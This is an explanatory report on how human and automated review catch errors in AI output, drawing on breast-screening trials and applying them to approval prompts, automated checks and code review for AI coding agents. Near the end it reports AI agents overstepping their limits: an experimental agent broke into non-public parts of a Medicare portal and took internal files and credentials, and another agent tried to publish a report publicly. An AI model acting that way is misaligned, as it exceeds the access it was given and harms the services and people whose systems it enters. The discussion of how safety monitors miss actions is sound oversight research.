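In one version of a mock malpractice case, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it. The abstract *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 mock jurors (75%) sided with the patient in the first version and 74 of 140 (53%) in the second. The second figure is close to what the team had found for cases without AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist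 Malpractice Liability* (2026).

The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the experiment measured blame, not accuracy. It also can't show whether the difference in blame came from reading the scan twice or from reading it before seeing the AI's answer. The experiment is relevant to automation bias mainly through incentives. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes earlier work by the same team in which mock jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. A reviewer who expects more blame for overruling the AI than for following it has a reason to follow it even against their own evidence. If judging first removes some of that extra blame, reviewers may feel freer to disagree, although nobody in the experiment reviewed a scan under that pressure.

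### Hiding the first answer or naming its source

Blinding prevents copying more reliably than telling the reviewer to think independently, because the reviewer has nothing to copy. In English screening it takes one software setting. The main ongoing burden is arbitrating disagreements, which rose by 2 women per 1,000 when the second reader was blinded. Newly qualified readers also lose the chance to learn from an experienced colleague's opinion.

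Hiding the AI's output until the reviewer has given their own answer suits outputs that are short and easy to compare, such as a yes or no, a category or a figure. It takes much more work for a long report or a computer program, because the reviewer has to do the whole task again. An organisation could still do this for a sample of outputs, or hide only the conclusion until the reviewer has looked at the evidence.

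Telling reviewers where the first answer came from takes almost no effort. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was a person or the AI, and in 13.6% when they did not. They had also received a summary of the AI's accuracy and typical failures, so when they knew the source, they knew which mistakes to look for. A label alone may help less. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labeled as AI-generated, but relied on it just as much and were no more accurate.

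### Reasons, explanations and rewards

Asking for a reason makes a reviewer stop and think, but if only those who reject the AI's answer have to give one, accepting it becomes the easy option. Cîrlig and colleagues asked trainees for a reason whenever they changed a rating, or their confidence in it, after seeing the AI's output. Trainees could answer that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it over their own judgement, or that they had another reason. These answers help to separate cases where the AI directed attention to real evidence from cases where the trainee deferred to it. The experiment had no group that could change ratings without giving a reason, so it doesn't show whether the requirement reduced copying. *First Impressions* (2026) cites some direct evidence from outside radiology, an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined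 with guided reflection made people less reliant on AI and more accurate.

AI explanations may also help. In the Milan experiment, adding a heatmap of the image areas behind each AI rating roughly halved the share of wrong AI ratings that radiologists followed, to 17.8% when they saw the AI rating first and 17.2% when they judged first. But the heatmap readings always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain part of the drop. Pesapane also warns that a heatmap shows which areas influenced the AI's rating but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

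Another option is to reward reviewers for accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which paying people for correct answers made them more likely to override wrong AI advice. In one experiment, people without this payment declined to answer about 35% of the time when they had no advice, but only 1% of the time when they had AI advice. Payment raised the rate with AI advice to only 7%. For a reviewer, "I don't know" is often the most useful response, because it sends the case to someone else.

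### Planting known errors

An organisation can also plant errors in a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches, as the Milan researchers did with their altered ratings. This directly measures *d1*, the share of errors that review catches. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. With one planted error in every 50 outputs, the reviewer has to check 5,000 outputs to encounter 100 of them, and the planted errors add about 2% to the reviewer's work.

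The result applies only to mistakes like the planted ones. A reviewer who notices every altered figure may still miss a plausible argument that rests on a false assumption. The organisation also needs a dependable way to remove missed planted errors before anyone acts on them.

Planting errors also changes the reviewer behaviour it is meant to measure. If 1% of outputs are already wrong, planting an error in one of every 50 roughly triples the share of errors the reviewer sees. The Swedish readers, whose list was half cancers, found more cancers than the original readers but also raised many more false alarms. A smaller shift in that direction may be welcome where real errors are so rare that reviewers stop expecting them. But the measured catch rate then holds only while the planting continues, and a reviewer who learns that it has stopped may go back to checking less.

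## Workload, cost and choosing which cases get full review

Blinding, arbitration and planted errors all take up reviewers' time, most of which already goes to outputs with nothing wrong. Triage uses a risk score to decide how much human review each case gets. Researchers have tested it in a large randomised trial of breast screening, and the Danish capital region uses it routinely.

### The Swedish trial

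The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

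The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after reading the images without them. They had instructions to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

The last three rows of the table come from the trial's two-year follow-up, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

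| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Consensus meetings | 1,958 | 2,023 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Consensus meetings, where two radiologists settle difficult cases together, take longer than a reading, but their number hardly changed. Even if each meeting took as long as five readings, total workload would still have fallen by about 40%.

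The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. This "non-inferior" result rules out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't show that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers.

The sensitivity figures are harder to interpret because the AI-supported group had 65 more cancers in total (76 more found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers), although random assignment should have made the two groups about equally likely to have cancer. Leaving chance aside, the other group probably had about 65 similar tumours that nobody had found yet. A fair comparison is about 77% sensitivity with AI and 74% without if all of those tumours would have stayed harmless, or about 80% and 62% if all of them were dangerous. Most of the extra cancers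 found at screening were invasive, and none were low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, so the true gap is probably larger than 3 percentage points.

### Triage or marks?

The trial changed several things at once in the AI-supported group. Most women had one reader instead of two, the readers knew the risk score, and they could see the AI's marks on the riskier images. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of triage from that of the marks. A third group with double reading and marks, but no triage, would have helped separate them.

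Showing readers the score may also matter. Hernström and colleagues did this deliberately, to make readers more willing to recall women in the high-risk group and less willing to recall those in the low-risk group. The Swedish radiologists whose reading list was half cancers had changed their willingness to recall women in the same way, but unintentionally.

Removing a second reader is unlikely to increase cancer detection by itself. Most plausibly, triage saved the labour, while the scores and marks helped readers find the extra cancers. An organisation that copies the triage without giving its reviewers similar help will therefore probably save labour but may not detect more.

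### Germany and Denmark

The German PRAIM study kept two readers for every woman and used AI to direct their attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The AI system tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged any of the most suspicious 1.5% to be clear, the system showed an alert. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, and 204 of the women in those 1,077 cases had cancer.

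After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram. Some used it to read the "normal" mammograms, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways, but PRAIM is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

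The tags also affected how long radiologists spent reading each mammogram. The median time was 16 seconds for a mammogram tagged normal, 30 seconds for one with no tag and 99 seconds for one with an alert.

In November 2021, Denmark's capital region began having one radiologist read low-risk mammograms and two read the rest with AI help. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it. Readings fell by 33.5%, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46%.

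The before-and-after comparison could mislead because women in the AI period had waited about five months longer since their previous screen, which gives tumours more time to grow. But *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, by the programme's head, Vejborg (2026), also compares women with similar gaps between screens. Among those who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, the detection rate rose from 6.4 per 1,000 before AI to 9.6 with it, so the longer wait doesn't seem to explain the whole rise.

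The drop in recalls looks larger because it is measured from an unusually high year. The recall rate with AI was about the same as the 2.5% that Vejborg gives for the earlier screening round, which ended in September 2020.

Denmark doesn't separate triage from decision support either. The medical publisher EMJ reported that Lauritzen's team planned to measure the two effects individually.

### Triage by agreement

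MASAI and Denmark used the score to assign readers before anyone had looked at the images. The Aberdeen study instead simulated having a person read first, with the AI tool replacing the second reader only when it agreed with the first.

In one version, de Vries and colleagues let the AI tool replace the second reader whenever its result matched the first reader's, whether that was a recall or an all-clear. This cut reading work by 44% and missed one cancer that routine reading had found. In another, the tool replaced the second reader only when both results were all-clear. This cut reading work by 37%, missed none of the cancers found by routine reading, and reduced recalls by 12.2%.

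The simulations assume that people would read the same way if they knew AI might be the only other reader. They also leave out the roughly 10% of mammograms that the tool didn't read because they fell outside its intended use. Two people would still have to read those, which would reduce a 44% saving to about 39% across the whole programme.

### Where the saved work reappears

When an AI reader flags more cases than a human reader would, it creates more disagreements that somebody has to settle. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of replacing the second human reader with AI at five NHS services, using the records of 115,973 women.

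| | Two people | One person and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial readings | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration readings | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total, with an arbitration counted as five readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The net saving depends on how long arbitration takes. The factor of five between arbitration time and reading time comes from an older study, in which an arbitration averaged 132 seconds and a single reading 25 seconds. If an arbitration took as long as ten readings, the saving would be 21%. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration took as long as about 25 readings.

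The remaining work may also fall on staff who are in shorter supply. In some services, radiographers do initial readings but not arbitration, so replacing a reader with AI frees radiographers but takes up more of radiologists' time. The saving also depends on how many people arbitrate each case. When de Vries and colleagues combined their second version of triage with the extra review of AI flags, the saving was 31% with one arbitrator, 25% with two and 19% with three.

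Recalls can also use up saved time. Vejborg estimates that examining one recalled woman takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings. At that rate, the 83 extra recalls in MASAI's AI-supported group took as much work as about 2,500 to 4,200 readings, or 5% to 9% of the readings saved. A less precise AI system could add far more work.

These savings can also change after installation. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI system in the background at two London services in 2023 and 2024, with a threshold based on data from around 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer mammography machines and changes in how people read mammograms were among the likely causes. The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In live use, the extra flags would have gone to arbitration.

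### What each arrangement costs

Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, modelled four ways of reading mammograms in the UK screening programme. They followed simulated women from their first invitation at age 50 until death, and measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The table compares each option with the current practice of using two human readers.

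| Readers | Lifetime cost per woman invited | QALYs gained per woman invited | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | – | – | 1,545 |
| One person and AI | −£31 | 0.00019 | 1,506 |
| AI alone | −£160 | 0.00009 | 1,535 |
| Two people and AI | +£73 | 0.00023 | 1,491 |

Adding AI to two human readers improved health the most, but at £317,423 per QALY it cost far more than the model's £20,000 threshold for good value. Replacing one reader with AI saved money and slightly improved health. Replacing both was the best value in every run of the model at that threshold.

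Almost all of that value comes from saved money. The average health gain from AI alone is worth £1.80 per woman at £20,000 per QALY. The margin of error extends to a loss worth about £15, but even that is small next to a saving of £160. In the model, AI alone is therefore nearly certain to be the best value, even though it is unclear whether it is better for women's health.

Keeping one human reader alongside the AI costs about £128 more per woman than using AI alone. In the model, it prevents 29 more deaths per 100,000 women, at roughly £440,000 per death prevented.

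The savings depend on a staffing cost of £25.11 per reading. At the average radiologist's salary in the model, that would pay for about 20 minutes' work, but a single reading took 25 seconds in the study that Kelly and colleagues relied on. The figure also allows for locum staff, workload and arbitration, but it still deserves scrutiny. If a reading cost less than the £5.91 per screen charged for the AI, replacing a reader would save nothing on reading. When Hill and Roadevin doubled the AI's cost, AI alone was still the best value.

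The model's accuracy figures come from the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, and its licence price comes from a different AI product. It assumes that AI finds the same mix of early, late and harmless cancers as human readers do, that women's attendance doesn't change, and that the AI's performance stays constant. Hill and Roadevin caution that the wider advantages of AI remain largely theoretical until there is evidence from UK clinics. The EDITH trial, with nearly 700,000 women, is meant to provide some.

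There are other reasons to hesitate over using AI alone. In a Danish simulation that Vejborg describes, an AI system set to match radiologists' sensitivity produced 5,825 false alarms, against the radiologists' 2,107. Jessie Gommers, first author of the final MASAI paper, says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

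### A staffing example

Suppose a team handles 10,000 AI outputs a week and each review takes one minute. As in the earlier examples, 1% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of errors, and a second reviewer catches 40% of those the first missed. The AI system gives each output a risk score. If the score works well, the riskiest 10% of outputs contain 60 of the week's 100 errors, the next 40% contain 30, and the lowest-risk 50% contain 10. If it works badly, the same groups contain 40, 30 and 30.

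| Plan | Hours a week | Errors caught, good score | Errors caught, bad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything twice | 333 | 76 | 76 |
| Review everything once | 167 | 60 | 60 |
| Riskiest 10% twice, the rest once | 183 | 70 | 66 |
| Riskiest 10% twice, lowest-risk half not at all, the rest once | 100 | 64 | 48 |

MASAI saved hours by moving from the first plan to something like the third, which cuts the hours by 45%. A team that reviews everything only once would add 10% to its hours by adopting the same plan. That could still be worthwhile, because with a good score the team would catch about ten more errors in those 17 extra hours. Reviewing everything else a second time would take another 150 hours and catch only about six more.

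With a good score, the last plan catches more errors than reviewing everything once and takes 40% less time, but leaving the lowest-risk half unreviewed costs more than it saves. Skipping that half saves about $3,300 a week at $40 an hour. It also lets through six errors that a reviewer would have caught, which cost $6,000 at $1,000 each. This pays off only if the skipped half contains fewer than about six errors, or one in 900 outputs. With a bad score, the missed errors cost $18,000 a week, and the saving is still $3,300.

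The team may not notice if the score gets worse. Reviewers would then catch 48 errors a week instead of 64, but they would also catch fewer if the AI system had improved. The team can't tell from its records which has happened unless someone checks a random sample of the unreviewed outputs.

### Errors with a low risk score

A risk score is least useful for errors that the AI system can't detect. In breast screening, the score is the system's estimate of how likely cancer is, so a cancer it misses gets a low score. If nobody reads low-scoring mammograms, that low score also prevents the human review that could have caught the error.

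In the Danish results, radiologists found 14 cancers among 53,438 mammograms that the AI system had scored as low risk. According to Vejborg, all 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous screen. The radiologists had the earlier images, which the AI system lacked. The misses therefore had a common cause, so a second AI system without those images might well have missed the same cancers.

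Tests on old records can understate how many errors a risk score misses. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that only 1.8% of the cancers detected at screening in Norway were in the 70% of mammograms with the lowest scores, but human readers had already been able to see those cancers. The 10% of mammograms with the highest scores included 93% of the cancers detected at screening and only 38% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. No score could have found every interval cancer, but a team that tests its risk score only against errors its reviewers have already caught will probably overestimate how well it works.

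Some groups may be at higher risk of having a cancer that AI scores low. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers in women with previous breast surgery or biopsy markers in the breast. The AI tool had given eight a low score and one a high score. In MASAI, screening found more cancers overall in the AI-supported group than in the other group, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40). Lobular tumours can be hard to see, but the difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that found no tendency for AI to give these tumours low scores.

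Eisemann and colleagues used PRAIM to estimate what would have happened if no radiologist had read the lowest-risk mammograms, those the AI tagged normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI. Cancer detection would have been almost the same as with AI and two readers, because only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group had a normal tag. Radiologists had recalled 1,905 women with that tag to find those 20.

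The count of 20 cancers may be too low, because it leaves out those that the radiologists also missed. In the group without AI, where radiologists couldn't see the tags, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI system had classed as normal. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891, a little over half the rate. Chance or the way radiologists chose their cases could explain the gap, but we would also expect it if a "normal" tag made them search less carefully. PRAIM had no long-term follow-up to settle the question, and in February 2026 Vejborg still listed interval cancers as the next thing to study in Denmark.

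Keeping one reader for low-risk cases is the obvious protection, but it takes a lot of time. The Danish radiologists read about 3,800 low-risk mammograms for each cancer they found, which is roughly 64 hours of work at a minute each. A less time-consuming option is to decide in advance that certain cases get a full review whatever their score, such as those where the AI system lacks information that a person has.

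The choice of which outputs get full review should also depend on the cost of an error, since a risk score usually measures only its likelihood. An output with a 0.1% chance of a $100,000 error has an expected cost of $100, twice that of an output with a 5% chance of a $1,000 error. Ranking by likelihood alone could leave the first output unreviewed.

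## Approving an AI agent's actions before they run

A screening programme has one decision to check for each woman, but an AI agent turns a single request into a long series of actions, any of which can do harm as soon as it runs. A coding agent asked to tidy up a software project may open forty files, edit six, install a package and delete a folder. To review this work in advance, a person has to check individual commands.

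The AI company Anthropic originally built its coding agent, Claude Code, to show the user an approval prompt and wait for an answer before running a command or changing a file. This was pre-decision review at a very high volume. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers using these prompts face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

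Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. This limits the errors that approval prompts can catch, just as the North Carolina pharmacists were limited by reaching under a third of eligible patients.

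### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced approval prompts with an automated check as the default for individual and team subscribers. A separate AI model now reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on how well people use the prompts.

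A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command did not run. The automated check judged the same commands.

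| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the check blocked 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. In the earlier example of $1,000 errors, those six extra catches are worth about 6 cents per output, which pays for about five seconds of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour.

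Testers refused a dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the late cases may have included a larger share of people who click through prompts quickly. Fatigue within the session also can't be the whole problem, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in the session.

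Anthropic was testing its own product in this study and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands they saw were clearly dangerous, which probably helped them. The true rate for working developers could be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times higher to match the check.

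The published results also cover only dangerous commands, so the check's false alarm rate has to come from a separate test.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded them for harm the user had not explicitly asked for. It found serious harm, such as deleted rows in a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Rates among flagged sessions also don't show how often harm occurs in all sessions.

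### Approving a plan or approving each step

Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests, but 39% of plans. In plan mode, the agent sets out its intended actions, and the user can edit, approve or reject the whole plan before anything happens. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that the company introduced plan mode because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and because users most want to exercise judgement on the overall strategy.

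The gap suggests that people review better when they are asked a few large questions instead of many small ones. A plan is in ordinary language, is usually the only one to review, and arrives before the user has started waiting for a result. A command can be cryptic, and a user who has just approved thirty harmless ones has little reason to expect the next to be different.

There are other explanations. Most commands are routine, so a 3% rejection rate may be close to correct, while plans often need changes because the user's request was vague. People may also reject a plan in order to revise it, even when it contains no error. And people who ask for a plan may be more careful, or have harder tasks, than people who don't.

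The two percentages also have different denominators. If a task involves one plan and 16 permission requests, and users reject each request independently 3% of the time, they will reject at least one request in 39% of tasks, which matches the rate for plans. With 50 requests, the figure is 78%. Real rejections probably cluster in a few difficult tasks, which would lower both estimates, but the gap is still smaller per task than per item.

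None of this shows that reviewers catch more errors in plans, because nobody planted bad plans and counted how many got through. Plans also can't reveal a harmful step that the agent adds later. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website, but an automated check stopped it. The original plan would have looked fine. Plan approval is therefore best at catching a wrong goal or method, and the individual steps need a separate check.

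### How the automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check. Actions that only read information run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project, because developers can look at those edits later and reverse them. The recoverable share of the harm in the break-even formula is close to 1 for such edits, so there is little reason to check them in advance.

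A model reviews the remaining actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second reasons more carefully about any action the first flags. This is similar in effect to arbitration in breast screening.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

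The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through some harmful actions that the first stage caught. The false alarm rates come from 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff. Because only 52 actions were used to estimate the miss rates, the true miss rate for the two stages combined could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up old versions of some code may mean only the copies on their own computer, not the ones they share with colleagues. The command is the same whether or not the user meant it, so the check has to work out what the user intended.

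The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, since a persuasive explanation could lead it to allow a bad action. This is the same idea as blinded reading. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its earlier commands made the check worse at catching unwanted actions.

The company doesn't recommend replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with the check, and the August article still advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves. That advice is useful only if they read these requests more carefully than the testers did. Asking for approval less often might help, but the study didn't test people who saw only a few important requests.

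### What the break-even rule implies

The table gives each check's break-even recoverable share, which is its detection rate divided by the audit's, assuming as before that an audit catches 80% of errors and costs the same as the check.

| Check before the action | Share of harmful actions caught | Better than the audit if the recoverable share is |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, all sessions | 13.6% | below 17% |
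| Testers, early in a session | 17% | below 21% |
| Testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | below 6% |
| Automated check, same commands | 89% | anything |
| Automated check, 52 real actions | 83% | anything |

Human approval prompts, with a catch rate of 13.6%, prevent more harm than a later audit only when the harm is nearly permanent, such as leaking confidential data or deleting the only copy of a file. When a team can mostly restore the damage from a backup, the audit prevents more harm even though it comes later. The automated check, which catches 83%, is better than the audit however much of the harm is recoverable, because it catches more and catches it sooner. This assumes that the audit catches 80%. If it caught 95%, the automated check would be better only when less than about 87% of the harm was recoverable.

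Cost further weakens the case for human prompts. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, each harmful action costs $1,000, and a prompt takes five seconds of a developer's time at $40 an hour. Each prompt then costs about 5.6 cents and prevents an average of 1.4 cents of harm. It pays for itself only if a harmful action does more than about $4,100 of damage. At the same error rate and $1,000 of harm, a check that catches 89% of harmful actions prevents 8.9 cents of harm per action, and its false alarms cost little because a blocked agent usually tries something else.

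Approval prompts could still make sense for a few kinds of action that could do very large harm. Prompting for every action is hard to justify, because harmless requests take up time and may train people to approve harmful ones.

### Reviewing code before it is merged

Developers usually review an agent's finished code again before adding it to a product, through a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject. This is also review before a decision, but it involves fewer and much larger items than approval prompts do.

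*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer, and by April 2026 the company had roughly reached it. The total number of pull requests was then 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

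| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. The number with a written human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, slightly faster than the number of reviewers, while the number without one rose from about 61 to 245. Reviewers seem to have each done roughly as much detailed reviewing as before, and approved the rest without comment or left it to software.

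The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse. Automated review may have made up for the missing human review, or much of the human review may never have caught many serious faults. But a reversal happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change. He and colleagues caution that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

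Open-source projects show a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at AI research software on GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted code and 46% for other code. Comments on other code may have fallen because the same reviewers had more to read, though some of that code was probably written with undetected AI help.

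Studies disagree on whether AI-written code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written pull requests at their company took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

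*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who could compare their experience with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said it was now more common for their reviews to be less thorough than they wanted, and 19% said it was less common. Similarly, 60% said pull requests that were too large were more common, and 13% said they were less common. Only about 9% of those invited took part, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to respond.

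AI-written code can also remove information that reviewers used to decide how closely to check a change. One interviewee used to review less strictly when the author had a good record, but now reviewed every pull request as strictly as an intern's, because the author might not have written or even read the code. In the survey, 49% said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain a change, while 26% said it had become less common.

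Using AI to help with reviews did not clearly relieve the pressure. Most respondents thought it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues think this is most likely because heavy workloads lead people to use AI. They recommend moving some of the work to authors, for example by requiring them to run an AI review and fix the problems it finds before asking a colleague to look.

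A rushed review before merging is usually less dangerous than a rushed approval of a command, because a team can often remove faulty code before it does much damage, provided someone notices the fault. In one case from the interviews, an AI-written fix solved the reported problem but broke something that affected how almost everyone saw their email, and the team realised only after merging it.

### An agent in a Medicare data portal

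In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the company's statement, reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the agent was looking for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it gained access to non-public parts of the service, ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

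OpenAI discovered this in an after-the-fact audit, when it searched billions of past training and evaluation runs following a separate incident in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents released in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
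| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

The audit still had some value, since the agency learned from it about a weakness that someone else could have used. But no later review could undo the access, and the delays meant the weakness could stay open for almost three months. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the response. The first account was also incomplete, since the September email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but the later statement lists credentials among what the agent retrieved.

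Human approval probably couldn't have prevented the breach. Spending one second on each of a billion runs would take about 280,000 hours, and a run can contain many actions. Approving the plan wouldn't have helped either, because a request for public spending figures looks harmless. An automated check or limits on what the agent could reach would have had to stop it at the step where it went beyond public information. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and more monitoring.

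### How far the evidence from screening applies

Reviewing an agent's actions is like breast screening in two ways. Serious errors are rare, so a reviewer mostly sees sound work, and reviewers get tired.

The skill and motivation of the reviewers differ much more. By the narrower definition, London's two readers and arbitrators caught 73% of cancers, while the testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Finding cancer is the readers' job, and they have trained for it extensively. A developer facing an approval prompt is trying to finish something else, and the quickest way to continue is to approve. Screening therefore indicates what careful review can achieve, but it is a poor guide to how well approval prompts will work by default.

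Mammogram readers also answer the same question every time, but whether an agent's command is harmful depends on what the user asked for and what else is on the system. Deleting a folder can be correct in one session and disastrous in another. A catch rate measured on one kind of action may not apply to other kinds.

An agent's harmful actions may never come to light, whereas missed cancers usually do. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because a different incident made it search old records. Anthropic's set of 52 real unwanted actions has a related weakness. It contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it omits harmful actions that nobody noticed. Old screening records are similarly biased towards cancers that human readers could already see.

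Finally, an agent reacts to being blocked, whereas a tumour doesn't change because someone has looked at it. When an action is blocked, Claude Code is instructed to look for a safer way to do the task, and it usually finds one. But if an agent keeps proposing harmful actions, the check has more chances to miss one. If a check has an 89% chance of catching each harmful action, independently of the others, it has about a 30% chance of missing at least one of three. Claude Code therefore stops relying on the automated check after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, and goes back to asking the user.

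## Stepping in while the system is working

A user who switches off an agent's approval prompts can still watch it work and stop it. They can stop it in time only if the problem produces a visible sign, someone is watching when the sign appears, that person has time to understand it, and the control they use works.

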